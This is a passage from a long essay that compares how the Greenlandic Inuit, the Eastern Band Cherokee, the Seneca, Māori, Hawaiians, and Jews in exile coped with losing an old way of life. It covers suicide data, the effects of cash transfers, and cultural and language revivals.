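Bjerregaard and Larsen also compared surveys from 1993–94 and 2005–10, which did not visit exactly the same villages. The share of women who had seriously considered suicide in the past year rose from 7 to 15 per cent in the west coast villages, but stayed at about 9 per cent in the towns. Bjerregaard and Larsen suspect that young people have come to prefer town life, partly because there is so little to do in a village. Some young villagers may be unhappy because they can't join the new way of life, rather than because they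 miss the old one.

As Gone noted, Inuit elsewhere went through a similar rise in suicide at other times. According to CTV News, Hicks said it began among the first generation born in towns, in the 1960s in north Alaska, the 1970s in Greenland and the 1980s in Nunavut. The rise need not be permanent, since *The Transition from the Historical Inuit Suicide Pattern* (2013) records a decrease in Alaska after 1986.

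### Drink, childhood and the move to town

Alcohol is an obvious possible cause. The authorities first allowed its sale to the general population in 1955. Imports then rose from 6 litres of pure alcohol per adult in 1960 to 22 litres in 1987, according to *Three lifestyle-related issues of major significance for public health among the Inuit*. The suicide rate also reached its highest level, 140, in 1987, according to *Season of birth is different in Inuit suicide victims*.

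But drinking and suicide did not rise and fall together from year to year. *Accentuation of suicides but not homicides with rising latitudes of Greenland* finds no significant correlation between the two. It reports alcohol consumption of 18 to 19 litres in the mid-1970s and 18 to 22 litres in the mid-1980s, while the suicide rate more than doubled. By 2012 Greenlanders were drinking slightly less than Danes (Aage 2012, *Alcohol in Greenland 1951–2010*), yet their suicide rate was about seven times Denmark's.

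Much of the harm from drinking may appear a generation later, in the drinkers' children. Up to 65 per cent of Greenlanders born between 1965 and 1995 say there were alcohol problems in their childhood home, compared with under 40 per cent of those born before 1945. In a recent survey of people aged 15 to 34, 41 per cent of women and 12 per cent of men said that someone had sexually abused them before they were 18. People who grew up with frequent alcohol problems or sexual abuse have up to four times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts. Seidler and colleagues point out that childhood adversity and youth suicide have been lower among the youngest Greenlanders than among those born in the 1970s and 1980s.

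Childhood adversity seems the best-supported explanation of how the harm reached the young. It doesn't fit perfectly, because women report far more sexual abuse but men die by suicide far more often. However, women think about suicide more than men do, and men tend to use more lethal methods. Childhood adversity also doesn't explain why so many parents began to drink heavily, so it may be one of the ways modernisation did damage rather than a competing explanation.

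The moves themselves probably explain less. In 1951, 68 per cent of Greenlanders lived in villages of fewer than 500 people, and by 2010 only 15 per cent did. But suicide also rose among those who stayed in the villages, which suggests that uprooting people was not the main harm. And by the 2000s, most of the young people who died by suicide had been born long after the main wave of moves.

Bjerregaard and Larsen suggest another reason the suicide rate stayed high while drinking fell. People may have come to see suicide as a more acceptable answer to their problems. If so, the epidemic could continue even after its original causes were gone.

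### What home rule changed

Danes planned and staffed much of the modernisation, so Greenlanders had little say over the fastest change in their history. They gained home rule in 1979 and wider self-government in 2009. The suicide rate more than doubled within a few years of home rule, but this doesn't rule out outside control as a cause, because the young people who died in the early 1980s had grown up under Danish administration.

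In the newest figures, Landslægeembedet, the office of Greenland's chief medical officer, counted 50 suicides in 2025, a rate of 88 per 100,000 and the highest since at least 2018. Among people aged 20 to 24, all born more than twenty years after home rule began, the rate was just over 600. The office divides by all residents, including Danes, whereas Seidler and colleagues counted only people born in Greenland. If nearly all the dead were born in Greenland, the 2025 rate by their method would be close to 100, about the same as in the 1990s. A single year's count can be unusually high by chance, but there has been no lasting fall in the rate since 2009.

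In British Columbia, self-governing bands had far fewer youth suicides than others. Greenland's experience is weaker evidence than it looks against self-government being the reason, because the two kinds of self-government are very different. A band of a few hundred people may run its own school, while a village in East Greenland answers to a government across the ice sheet in Nuuk, where people speak a considerably different dialect. That government also depends on a large yearly grant from Denmark. Home rule brought power much closer to the people of Nuuk than to the villagers of the east, and suicide fell in Nuuk. But Nuuk also has the highest incomes, so we can't tell which helped.

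Suicide has remained common in Greenland despite better services and improved health. Greenlanders live about five years longer than they did 20 years ago, according to Statistics Greenland. None of the 50 people who died by suicide in 2025 had approached the health service about suicidal thoughts in their last week. The chief medical officer's report also stresses that alcohol was involved in every case with information about it, but there were only 10 such cases, and doctors may not mention alcohol when a person was sober.

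### The casino payments

The Eastern Band descends from Cherokee who stayed in the southern Appalachians when the United States forced most of their nation west in the 1830s, so their old way of life had ended generations before the casino opened. The case can show how money affects people long after such a loss, but not whether it would have helped at the time.

In 1993 a team led by E. Jane Costello, a professor of child psychiatry at Duke University, started the Great Smoky Mountains Study, which followed 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13 in western North Carolina. A quarter were American Indian and most of the others were white. Interviewers questioned the children and their parents every year about psychiatric symptoms. By luck, the researchers had already done four years of interviews when the tribe began paying members an equal share of casino profits in 1996. The payments came twice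 a year, whether or not members worked, and grew from $500 a year to around $9,000 by 2006. Children's shares went into a trust fund until they left school.

The payments make a good natural experiment because every Cherokee family got them, regardless of how well it was coping, and its non-Indian neighbours did not. Usually it is hard to tell whether money improves children's health, because healthier families also tend to earn more.

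*Relationships between poverty and psychopathology* (2003) reported the first results. The payments lifted 14 per cent of the families out of poverty. Before the casino, the children in these families averaged 4.28 psychiatric symptoms, almost as many as children who stayed poor, while children who were never poor averaged 2.75. Four years after the payments began, the average for the children lifted out of poverty had fallen to 2.90, according to *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*, a review of such programmes. The children who stayed poor hardly improved.

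The children improved only in behavioural problems, such as aggression, rule-breaking and defiance of adults. Their anxiety and depression did not change. Costello told Science News that parents who escaped poverty "were better able to supervise their children". Supervision could plausibly keep a 13-year-old out of fights without making the child less sad.

Economists working with the same team found that the payments improved schooling and reduced crime. In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2008) compared children who had lived at home for six years while their families received the payments with those who had done so for two. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21. It also cut the chance of having committed a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 per cent. Parents did not work less, but they got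 on better with their children and used fewer drugs. Akee and colleagues cite an earlier census study that found more school dropouts on reservations that opened casinos. They think this happened because low-skilled workers moved in afterwards, a problem they avoided by following the same children over time.

### Into adulthood

The benefits lasted, but they changed. At 21, according to *Association of family income supplements in adolescence*, 30 per cent of the American Indians had a psychiatric disorder, against 36 per cent of the others. The difference was mainly in alcohol and cannabis problems, and the payments still had no effect on emotional disorders. By ages 25 and 30 the pattern had almost reversed. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) found that people whose families had received the payments averaged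 0.58 symptoms of anxiety, against 1.94 for the others, and about half as many symptoms of depression. They were healthier and better off, and fewer took risks or broke the law. But they had about as many alcohol symptoms as the others, and their social relationships were no better.

Copeland and colleagues suggest that the benefits shifted because people face different problems at different ages. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Everyone who received the payments was American Indian, so anything else that changed for American Indians or their neighbours could affect the comparison. For instance, drug deaths and suicides were rising in poor white communities in Appalachia, so the Cherokee may compare well partly because things were getting worse for their neighbours.

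Copeland and colleagues reply that people did better the longer their families had received the money. But their main test counts every non-Indian as having received it for zero years, so it partly repeats the comparison between Cherokee and non-Indians. A comparison among Cherokee only is more convincing. Of those who had been youngest when the payments began, 31 per cent had a disorder at age 21, against about 41 per cent of the two older groups. Payments received in adulthood made no difference.

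The next generation may have gained too. Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, studied the school test scores of children whose mothers had grown up with the payments. Ten more years of payments in the mother's childhood was associated with scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than otherwise expected, or roughly half a year of learning. The children's scores held steady while those of non-Indian children in the same counties fell, and a large gap between the two groups remained. Bruckner and colleagues also cite evidence that more tribal members died in accidents in months with large payments.

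Money doesn't seem to have such effects everywhere. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* (Sariaslan, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2021) studied more than 650,000 people in Finland, including siblings, and found that family income in childhood did not cause later psychiatric disorders, drug misuse or violent crime. But Finland's welfare state already protects poor children from much of the hardship that poverty brings in North Carolina. The Cherokee payments also helped mainly the poorest, so their effects may have come from ending hardship rather than from wealth itself.

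### Services from outside, income from within

Greenlanders received services that Danes designed, whereas the Cherokee received income from a business they owned. But the cases differ in too many other ways to show that money helps a people only when they control it. Greenland's modernisation came while the old life was ending and brought alcohol with it, while the Cherokee payments came generations after the loss. Researchers in Greenland counted suicides across the whole country, with no comparison group. Researchers in North Carolina counted symptoms, and the 349 American Indian children they studied were far too few to reveal a change in suicide.

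We also cannot separate the effects of money from those of control in either case. When Greenlanders gained home rule, they were already living with the results of thirty years of Danish policy. The Cherokee casino strengthened the tribe's government as well as raising its members' incomes. *Impacts of casinos on key pathways to health* explains that the United States legalised tribal casinos partly so that tribes could fund their own governments. About half the profits went to community services, and the tribe later built a school that teaches in Cherokee. Families may have benefited from the cheques, from the services or from belonging to a people whose situation had visibly improved.

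Two details suggest that money itself mattered. The three age groups of Cherokee children lived under the same tribal government, and the large building projects began only in 2001–02, when all of them were adults or nearly so. The groups differed mainly in how long their families had received the cheques. Non-Indian children whose families left poverty in the same years also behaved better, although they owned no share in a casino. But their parents may have escaped poverty by finding better jobs, which could help a child in other ways.

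The Cherokee results show that relieving poverty does children a lot of good, even in a people that lost its old way of life long ago. Greenland shows that housing and health care don't prevent despair when so much else changes at once. Neither case shows that wealth can replace purpose. Researchers counted the Cherokee children's symptoms but did not ask whether the children found their lives worthwhile. The parents also kept working, so the results reveal little about a future in which AI provided for everyone and nobody's work was needed.

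### A study that could separate them

A better study would compare four groups of similar communities. The first would receive cash from an outside government, and the second the same amount from a fund it owned and managed. The third would take control of its existing schools and clinics without new money. The fourth would carry on as before. If the second group did better than the first, that would suggest ownership matters beyond the money. If the third improved as much as the second, that would suggest money matters less than control.

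The study would have to be large. If each group had 20 communities of 1,000 people and Greenland's suicide rate of about 100 per 100,000, we would expect 200 suicides over ten years in a group that did not change. A fall of a third, to about 133, would be hard to attribute to chance, even if some deaths came in clusters. With only two communities in each group, the same improvement would be from 20 deaths to 13, which could easily be luck. Researchers should also ask people directly about purpose, and follow the children for at least twenty years, since the Cherokee payments took that long to show any effect on anxiety and depression.

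When many communities are waiting to take over their services and officials can negotiate with only a few at a time, a lottery could fairly decide who goes first, though no government should use one to deny self-rule to the losers. Alaska offers a partial model of money without new powers. It pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which averaged about $1,500 in the years that *Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality* examined, without giving Native villages any more control over their affairs. That study found no rise in serious injuries or deaths after the payments, in contrast to the accident findings for the Cherokee. But it looked only at the short term, and because almost everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, it had few people to compare them with.

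## Peoples who rebuilt their traditions: the Seneca, Māori and Hawaiians

Danish officials designed the Greenlanders' new way of life, but other peoples have built their own from what was left of the old one. The Seneca of western New York, one of the six nations of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were among them. Most Seneca sided with Britain in the American Revolution, and in 1779 American troops burned their towns and crops. In 1797 they sold most of the land they still had. By 1800, according to Crooked Lake Review's *Saints, Sinners and Reformers*, they were living on inadequate reservations, had lost their hunting grounds and were divided among themselves. The men had been hunters and warriors, but now there was little game and no war to fight, and many drank.

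### The code of Handsome Lake

In June 1799 Handsome Lake, an old Seneca chief who had been ill for nearly four years, collapsed into his daughter's arms and seemed to die. *The Code of Handsome Lake* (Keene, 2012) recounts that she dressed him for burial and sent for his relatives, who could find no heartbeat. He revived and said that messengers from the Creator had given him instructions for his people. He had more visions and preached until his death in 1815.

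Handsome Lake's followers call his teaching the Gaiwiio, or "good message". He kept the main yearly ceremonies, such as the midwinter festival. He forbade whiskey, witchcraft, love charms and abortion, and told the medicine societies, which held rites to cure the sick, to disband. Evidently not all of them obeyed, because *The Code of Handsome Lake, the Seneca Prophet* (Parker, 1913) still describes about a dozen. Handsome Lake adopted ploughs, cattle, warm houses and, apparently, the idea of hell from white people, and in one vision he met Jesus. But he did not want the Haudenosaunee to become white. *How the White Race Came to America* (Miami University, 2026) explains that he told them to live peacefully beside whites while practising a reformed version of their own religion.

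The most practical change was in men's work. Seneca women had always grown the corn, so a man who hoed a field was doing women's work. Quakers who arrived in 1798 offered tools and lessons, but they lacked the prophet's power to make farming honourable for men. Quaker visitors soon reported much less drinking and many more fenced fields, though they were judging their own project and may have overstated its success.

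We know the code only from recitations a century later. Edward Cornplanter, a Seneca leader descended from one of Handsome Lake's brothers, wrote down a version in the early 1900s, and a Baptist lay preacher translated most of it. Some of the rules may be later additions, and the Christian ideas could have been added at any point.

Women lost some of their standing. Seneca families traced descent through the mother, and a husband usually moved in with his wife's relatives. The code favoured separate households, each with a farming husband, and rebuked mothers who interfered in their daughters' marriages. But it also threatened wife-beaters with punishment after death. A woman whose husband had stopped drinking may have thought she was better off despite this loss of standing.

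An 1809 Quaker diary in the collection Beyond Penn's Treaty notes that Indians had killed two other women for witchcraft within a few months. The Seneca feared witches long before Handsome Lake, but his preaching made the fear more dangerous. The historian Matthew Dennis, quoted in Executed Today, argues that witch-hunting gave Handsome Lake a way to purge the people most likely to resist his changes.

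In 1821, six years after Handsome Lake's death, a chief known as Tommy Jemmy cut the throat of a woman called Kauquatau near Buffalo. Readex's *Murder! Or the Remarkable Trial of Tommy Jemmy* follows the case through the newspapers. His lawyers argued that a council of chiefs had condemned her as a witch, and that the Seneca had the right to carry out their own sentences on their own land. The jury accepted this. New York's legislature then claimed jurisdiction over the Seneca and pardoned Tommy Jemmy, though no court had convicted him. The killing was also one of the strongest assertions of Seneca self-rule in the period, which suggests that a people that regains control over its own affairs may use it against its weaker members.

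### Wallace's five stages

The American anthropologist Anthony Wallace spent years studying Handsome Lake, and in 1956 he proposed that movements like this one follow a common course. He called them revitalization movements, meaning deliberate, organised efforts by members of a society to build "a more satisfying culture". Glazier, in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, lists his five stages:

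1. **Steady state.** People's customs meet most of their needs.
2. **Individual stress.** War, disease or conquest makes the customs work less well, and more people suffer.
3. **Cultural distortion.** People cope in ways that make things worse, as the Seneca did with whiskey, and their habits no longer fit together.
4. **Revitalization.** Someone, usually in a vision, forms a new picture of the world and of how to live in it. The prophet gathers followers, adjusts the message to meet objections, and changes how people behave. The movement then settles into ordinary institutions.
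5. **New steady state.** The new customs work well enough that people stop looking for others.

This describes the Seneca well, except for the first stage, since they had been through more than a century of war, epidemics and fur trading before the Revolution. But Wallace built the theory with the Seneca in mind, so they are a weak test of it, and the Ghost Dance is a better one.

In 1889 Wovoka, a Northern Paiute man in Nevada, had a vision of visiting heaven. He taught that if Native people danced a certain dance, worked and lived in peace, the earth would renew itself and their dead would return. Delegates from the Plains came by train to hear him. People there also expected the buffalo to return, and some Lakota wore shirts that they believed would stop bullets. The movement reached the Lakota after the government had cut their rations. It ended for many of them in December 1890, when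 US soldiers massacred Lakota at Wounded Knee.

The first four stages are easy to find here, but the Lakota reached no new steady state. Wallace allowed for this by describing the stages as what happens when "the full course is run" (quoted in FoAM's *Revitalization Movements*). That makes the sequence nearly impossible to refute, because any movement that stops early can be counted as unfinished. His claim that success depends mainly on how realistic the doctrine is and how much force its opponents use is more useful. Handsome Lake told people to plough and stay sober, and had Quaker support. The Ghost Dancers expected the dead to return within a year or two, and they faced the army. Both differences fit this claim, so we can't tell which mattered more.

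The dates that prophets set may also have mattered. Handsome Lake made prophecies too, but he predicted that the world would end in 2100, so his followers have not had to deal with the failure of that prediction.

The Ghost Dance's prophecy failed, but some peoples kept practising the religion after Wounded Knee. The Kiowa of Oklahoma danced until about 1916, when government pressure stopped them, and a Dakota community in Saskatchewan practised a quiet form of the religion into the middle of the twentieth century. The anthropologist Alexander Lesser found in the 1930s that the Ghost Dance had led the Pawnee to revive ceremonies and games they had given up. Dancers in a trance saw dead relatives performing them, and taught them to others after waking. The historian Louis Warren argues that Wovoka's advice to work hard and keep the peace helped people adapt to wage labour. This seems right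 for some of his followers, though Lakota families waiting for the buffalo to return in 1890 probably weren't hoping to adapt to wage labour.

### Language nests

Māori and Hawaiians began their language revivals without a prophet, and parents could see within a few years whether their method worked. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the New Zealand government, reported in 1986 that about 90 per cent of Māori schoolchildren could speak Māori in 1913, 26 per cent in 1953 and about 5 per cent in 1975. Schools had punished children for speaking it, families had moved to the cities after the Second World War, and many parents thought English would serve their children better. The educator Rawiri Wright, in RNZ's *Concern over low percentage of Māori speaking te reo* (2024), puts the low point just before that war, at 30,000 speakers, but the school figures suggest the steepest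 loss among children came later.

By 1980 many grandparents who spoke Māori well had grandchildren who hardly spoke it. The first kōhanga reo, or language nest, opened near Wellington in 1982 to bring the two generations together. Fluent adults, many of them elderly, spoke only Māori to children under school age while they played, ate and sang. Families ran the nests themselves. By 1993 there were about 800 nests, with some 14,500 children. Many of these children lost the language once they entered English-speaking schools, so parents founded Māori-language schools.

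Hawaiians copied the Māori idea of the language nest. An 1896 law had made English the language of schooling, and by the early 1980s, by the usual estimate, fewer than 50 people under 18 spoke Hawaiian fluently. Some of them lived on Niʻihau, a privately owned island where Hawaiian was still the everyday language. Teachers and parents opened the first Pūnana Leo ("language nest") on Kauaʻi in 1984. They persuaded the state to change the law in 1986, and public schools began teaching in Hawaiian the next year. A few thousand pupils now attend such classes. A 2016 state report counted about 18,600 residents who spoke Hawaiian at home, but the US survey it used did not measure how well they spoke it.

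New Zealand has better figures. Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori's *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* (2025), from the Māori Language Commission, gives census counts of people who say they can hold a conversation in Māori about everyday things:

| Year | All speakers | Māori speakers | Share of Māori |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 160,527 | 130,485 | 24.8% |
| 2006 | 157,116 | 131,613 | 23.3% |
| 2013 | 148,395 | 125,352 | 20.9% |
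| 2018 | 185,955 | 159,645 | 20.6% |
| 2023 | 213,849 | 182,001 | 20.5% |

There are more speakers than at any earlier census in the table, but their share of the Māori population has fallen because that population has grown faster. Most of the fall came before 2013. Changes in how the census counts people make the years hard to compare.

The deaths of older speakers explain part of the fall. Between 2013 and 2018, the share of Māori aged 65 and over who said they spoke the language at least fairly well dropped from 29 to 20 per cent. Among those aged 20 to 24, it rose from 18 to 20 per cent. The revival has produced young speakers only about fast enough to replace the old ones. The young speakers may also speak it less well than the people they replace, but the surveys don't measure this reliably because people rate themselves. Among New Zealand public servants surveyed in 2021, 9.5 per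 cent said they spoke Māori at least fairly well, but only 6.0 per cent said they could hold an everyday conversation in it.

Preschools have had the most trouble. The number of children in Māori-language early education fell from 10,872 in 2002 to 9,393 in 2023. In 2012 the Waitangi Tribunal found that the government's funding and rules had helped push families away from kōhanga reo. Over roughly the same period, primary and secondary schools that teach mainly in Māori grew, but few pupils stay to the end. In 2024 these schools taught 15.2 per cent of Māori primary pupils but only 7.3 per cent of Māori secondary pupils.

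Te Taura Whiri also reports that people are using the language less at home. In a 2023 survey, 45 per cent of New Zealanders aged 35 to 44 said they spoke some Māori to children at home, but under 2 per cent spoke it as much as English. BERL's *Mapping Te Reo* (2025) finds that contact with other speakers, especially at home, is a major reason the language grows. If parents don't speak it at home, schools will have to revive it for every generation.

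### Governments give and take

The coalition that took office in New Zealand in 2023 promised to make government departments use English branding (Te Ao Māori News, *Less te reo and fewer Treaty clauses under new government*, 2023). In 2024 it moved $30 million from Māori language lessons for teachers to maths materials. An evaluation had found that 97 per cent of the teachers would recommend the course (AAP, *NZ minister's justification for axing Maori language program misleads*), but nobody had properly studied what their pupils learned. The education minister also barred nearly all Māori words from new books in a series that teaches five-year-olds to read English. RNZ (2025) found in a ministry document that only 27 of the 75 existing books had any Māori words, and that 26 of those had three at most.

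The same government funded other work in Māori education and broadcasting. The minister pointed to a new set of reading books entirely in Māori, and New Zealand National Party's *Māori education package and draft curriculum release as school starts* (2026) announced optional online language training for 50,000 teachers. The 2026 budget gave Māori broadcasting $48 million over four years, an average of $12 million a year, which two organisations must share. The head of one told Paewai and Natanahira (2026), in *Critics ask where targeted Māori funding is in Budget 2026*, that the organisation would otherwise have lost $16 million a year. The budget also set aside $21 million for growth in Māori-run schooling, out of $559 million for school property and growing rolls. That is nearly four per cent, not the roughly one per cent reported in Te Ao Māori News' *Tahua 2026 pours billions into health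 and infrastructure* (2026).

None of this threatens the language the way the old schools did. But a revival that relies on public money can lose a teacher-training course or a broadcaster whenever government policy changes. A revival that relies on families is safer, though harder to start.

### A navigator from Satawal

Hawaiians had lost the skill of navigating the open ocean without instruments, and no elder could teach it. Their ancestors had crossed thousands of kilometres this way, but by the twentieth century some scholars doubted that anyone had ever done so on purpose. In 1973 a group in Honolulu founded the Polynesian Voyaging Society to find out. It built a double-hulled canoe, the Hōkūleʻa, but had nobody who could navigate it to Tahiti without instruments.

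The society turned to Mau Piailug, a navigator from the small Micronesian island of Satawal, who was not Polynesian. His grandfather had taught him to steer by the rising and setting points of stars, by ocean swells and by birds. In 1976 he guided the canoe about 4,000 km to Tahiti, where thousands of people were waiting. Young people on Satawal were losing interest in navigation, and Piailug later agreed to train Hawaiians partly to keep it alive.

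One of them, Nainoa Thompson, also studied the stars in a Honolulu planetarium and developed his own star compass. In 1978 the canoe capsized, and a crew member, Eddie Aikau, died going for help. Thompson navigated to Tahiti and back in 1980. Lear hoped for a Crow poet who would use the past to create new ways of living, and Thompson did something similar as a navigator.

### Is a revived tradition a fake?

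Thompson's method drew on Micronesian lessons and work in a planetarium, so a sceptic could say that it is not Hawaiian navigation at all. *The Invention of Tradition*, a 1983 book edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, argued that many customs that seem ancient are recent, and that people often create them for political purposes. Anthropologists soon made similar arguments about the Pacific. Allan Hanson wrote in 1989 that the story of a single great fleet bringing the Māori to New Zealand owed much to European scholars, who had combined separate tribal accounts. Many Māori had since adopted the story. The same year, Roger Keesing argued that Pacific leaders were idealising a past that had often been violent and unequal.

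Haunani-Kay Trask, a Hawaiian scholar and activist, replied angrily that Hawaiians knew their past from their own families and language and did not need anthropologists to certify it. She also complained that the US Navy had used such scholarship against Hawaiians who wanted it to stop bombing the island of Kahoʻolawe. Saying that a people's traditions were invented can harm them, because courts and governments often recognise a people's rights only if its customs are old, but this harm doesn't show that Hanson was wrong about the fleet.

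A better reply is that every living tradition gets reworked, so if change made a tradition inauthentic, hardly any would be authentic. Europeans of the Renaissance made plenty of mistakes when they revived Greek and Roman art, and as the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins pointed out, nobody calls their work fake. Seneca traditionalists now defend a code that their ancestors knew as the new religion.

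This reply works against the charge of fakery, but it doesn't make every claim about the past true. A people can be wrong about how its ancestors arrived, just as it can be wrong about who is a witch. Whether life makes sense again, though, depends less on the age of a custom than on whether people can do it well or badly by standards they share. Hawaiian navigation easily meets this test, since a navigator either finds Tahiti or misses it. The Māori language meets it too, because a grandmother can tell at once whether a child is speaking properly. It is less clear that a ceremony people perform once a year for visitors meets it, even if the ceremony is old.

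### What the successes shared, and the missing failures

All three peoples still had someone or something to learn from. The Seneca had ceremonies they had never stopped performing, and Māori had grandparents who spoke the language fluently. Hawaiians had fewer native speakers, but they had about a century of Hawaiian-language newspapers, and they learned navigation from a teacher from outside Hawaii. All three peoples also involved children early and had places they controlled, such as a reservation or a family-run preschool.

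These peoples could also press the society around them for rights, whereas the Lakota Ghost Dancers had no court that could have stopped the army in time. The Seneca won over a jury in Buffalo. The Waitangi Tribunal's 1986 report led New Zealand to make Māori an official language the next year. Te Waha Nui's *Te reo Māori children's books survive despite policy changes* (2026) reports that the tribunal held an urgent hearing in 2026 at which Māori educators challenged the government's school policies. In 2019 Hawaii's supreme court ruled that the state must give children reasonable access to schooling in Hawaiian.

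This list is less informative than it looks, because it comes from peoples whose revivals lasted. Tenskwatawa, a Shawnee contemporary of Handsome Lake, also drank heavily until a vision changed him, and then preached against alcohol. He told his followers to reject white people's ways, and he and his brother Tecumseh built a town for many tribes in Indiana. American troops burned it in 1811. We know about him because of the war that followed. Other failed revivals may also have had elders, children and land of their own, but a prophet whose followers drifted away after one winter, or a preschool that closed when its only fluent grandmother died, would probably have left no record.

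## Jewish and Tibetan life in exile

The Seneca, Māori and Hawaiians rebuilt their traditions where their ancestors had lived. Jews kept theirs for nearly two thousand years without a state, and mostly far from the land they prayed about. Tibetans who followed the Dalai Lama to India have tried to do the same since 1959. Both peoples lost the power to rule themselves as nations but seem to have kept a firm idea of what they were supposed to do every day.

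### After the Temple

In 70 CE Roman troops destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem while putting down a Jewish revolt. Priests had sacrificed animals there every day, which Jews believed atoned for sin. Jewish law allowed sacrifice nowhere else, so the sacrifices stopped and the priests lost their main work. Jews could still hope to rebuild the Temple, as they had after the Babylonians destroyed the first one. In 132 they revolted again under Simon bar Kokhba, whom the leading rabbi Akiva reportedly took for the Messiah, the king who would deliver them. By 135 the Romans had crushed this revolt too, with enormous loss of life, and hardly any rabbis wanted another.

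After the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, a Jewish priest was in much the same position as a Crow warrior after the buffalo were gone. He couldn't offer a sacrifice, even badly, because there was no altar. But the rabbis, scholars of Jewish law, found other ways to serve the purpose of the sacrifices. In one of their stories, Rabbi Joshua grieves at the ruins because the place where Israel atoned for its sins is gone. His teacher, Yohanan ben Zakkai, tells him that acts of kindness atone just as well.

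Daily prayers followed the timetable of the daily offerings. At Passover, families now told the story of the escape from Egypt over a meal at home instead of bringing a lamb to the Temple. The rabbis also kept studying sacrifice in great detail. One of the six parts of the Mishnah, the collection of law they compiled around 200 CE, deals mainly with Temple offerings that nobody could then make. Later rabbis taught that studying the rules for an offering counted as making it. The old practice therefore stayed intelligible, in Dreyfus's sense, to people who had never seen it. Women ran much of the household ritual but rarely studied the law, so the new life probably didn't offer everyone the same purpose.

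The law also governed ordinary business. Jewish courts ruled on marriages, debts and injuries, under foreign rulers who often cared more about taxes than about how Jews settled disputes. A third-century rabbi in Babylonia made this arrangement easier by ruling that the law of the kingdom is law for Jews too. In Poland, the Council of the Four Lands later ran the Jews' common affairs, and Tikvah's *The Brilliant Failure of Jewish Foreign Policy* notes that it did so in Hebrew. Communities could use this power harshly. In 1656 Amsterdam's Jewish leaders expelled the young philosopher Baruch Spinoza and forbade other Jews to speak to him.

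### Yohanan ben Zakkai's escape

The traditional story credits much of this to Yohanan ben Zakkai, who opposed the first revolt. During the siege of Jerusalem, his pupils carry him out of the city in a coffin. He greets the Roman general Vespasian as emperor, and a messenger soon arrives with the news that Vespasian has become one. Vespasian offers him a favour. In the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic debate, he answers, "Give me Yavneh and its sages", referring to a town near the coast. He also asks Vespasian to spare the family of Gamaliel, a line of Jewish leaders (Posen Library's *Yoḥanan ben Zakkai’s Escape from Jerusalem*). In the traditional story, he then saves Judaism with the scholars he gathers at Yavneh.

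Historians doubt much of this story. Eyland (2003), in *Yohanan ben Zakkai*, counts four differing ancient accounts of the escape. In the version in Sefaria's *Swimming in the Sea of Talmud*, Yohanan asks only for Yavneh, where he will teach, establish prayer and keep the commandments. The Jewish historian Josephus, who went over to the Romans, claimed to have predicted Vespasian's rise, so storytellers may have borrowed the scene from him. The encyclopedia entry *Johanan ben Zakkai* describes the surviving picture of Yohanan's life as a mix of fact and legend. Tradition says he lived 120 years, like Moses, and spent 40 each on business, study and teaching. In the Talmud's account, he cures Vespasian's swollen foot by having someone the general dislikes walk past.

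A larger doubt is how much the rabbis achieved. The Forward's *Is Modern Rabbinic Judaism Based On A Myth?* describes how, in the 1960s, the historian Jacob Neusner and his students began to treat rabbinic Judaism as one of several ancient kinds of Judaism. Jewish scholars probably gathered at Yavneh after 70, but many historians now think that most Jews paid them little attention for centuries. If so, the rabbis' replacement for the Temple took hold slowly. We don't know how many Jews drifted away in the meantime, because nobody counted them.

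Even as a legend, the story shows what later rabbis thought they needed. In it, Yohanan does not ask Vespasian for Jerusalem. Tikvah finds two policies in the story: winning the protection of foreign rulers and keeping the law in Jewish hands.

### Memory without historians

The rabbis inherited a Bible full of history but wrote almost no history themselves. Yosef Hayim Yerushalmi, a historian at Columbia University, tried to explain this in *Zakhor* (1982), whose title is Hebrew for "remember". The verb occurs 169 times in the Bible, usually with Israel or God as the subject, according to the Posen Library's selection from *Zakhor*. Yet after Josephus, who wrote in the late first century, almost fifteen centuries passed before another Jew called himself a historian. The medieval philosopher Maimonides thought reading history was a waste of time.

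Yerushalmi's explanation is that the rabbis thought they already had all the history they needed. The Bible had shown them how God dealt with Israel, and they read later disasters as repetitions of earlier ones. *The Idea of History in Rabbinic Judaism* similarly argues that the rabbis looked for patterns and "thought like philosophers, not historians". Medieval Jews remembered the past through ritual instead. Harold Bloom's review of *Zakhor* in The New York Review of Books lists four ways they did so: they added prayers of repentance to the service, kept memorial books for the dead, held extra festivals after narrow escapes and fasted on the anniversaries of massacres.

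Plenty Coups said of the years after the buffalo were gone, "After this nothing happened." The rabbis might almost have said the same of the centuries after the Bible, since they thought little of what happened then was worth recording. But Jews still had prayers to say and laws to keep every day, and they could do these things well or badly. The Jewish case suggests that people can find their lives meaningful even if they no longer see their own times as a story worth telling.

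The Jewish case also complicates the idea that dwelling on a loss is harmful. Observant Jews prayed for the return to Jerusalem three times a day and would have scored very high on a Jewish version of the Historical Loss Scale. They mourned with set words on set days, which is roughly what Brave Heart thought the Lakota lacked. Nobody measured medieval Jews' depression, though, so we can't say the ritual kept them well.

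Some historians think Yerushalmi drew too sharp a line between memory and history. Amos Funkenstein argued that rabbis who interpreted the law knew that customs had varied by place and changed over time. Myers, in *Remembering Zakhor*, doubts that this shows much historical awareness, since a sixteenth-century rabbi might feel so close to a thirteenth-century one that he hardly noticed the years between them. Jews also wrote several histories after Spain expelled them in 1492. Yerushalmi knew this, but he thought the interest in history soon faded, while a new mystical account of exile spread almost everywhere.

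### Did exile mean leaving history?

In 1942, while the Nazis were murdering the Jews of Europe, the Hebrew novelist Haim Hazaz published "The Sermon". Its main character, Yudka, is a stonemason and a member of the Haganah, the Jews' secret defence force in British-ruled Palestine. He rarely speaks, but he asks to address a committee and tells it he opposes Jewish history. "We never made our own history, the Gentiles always made it for us," he says, in the translation quoted in Sapir's *Haim Hazaz, ‘The Sermon’*. He compares this to non-Jews lighting the stove for Jews on the Sabbath. He would tell schoolchildren that they have no history and can go outside to play.

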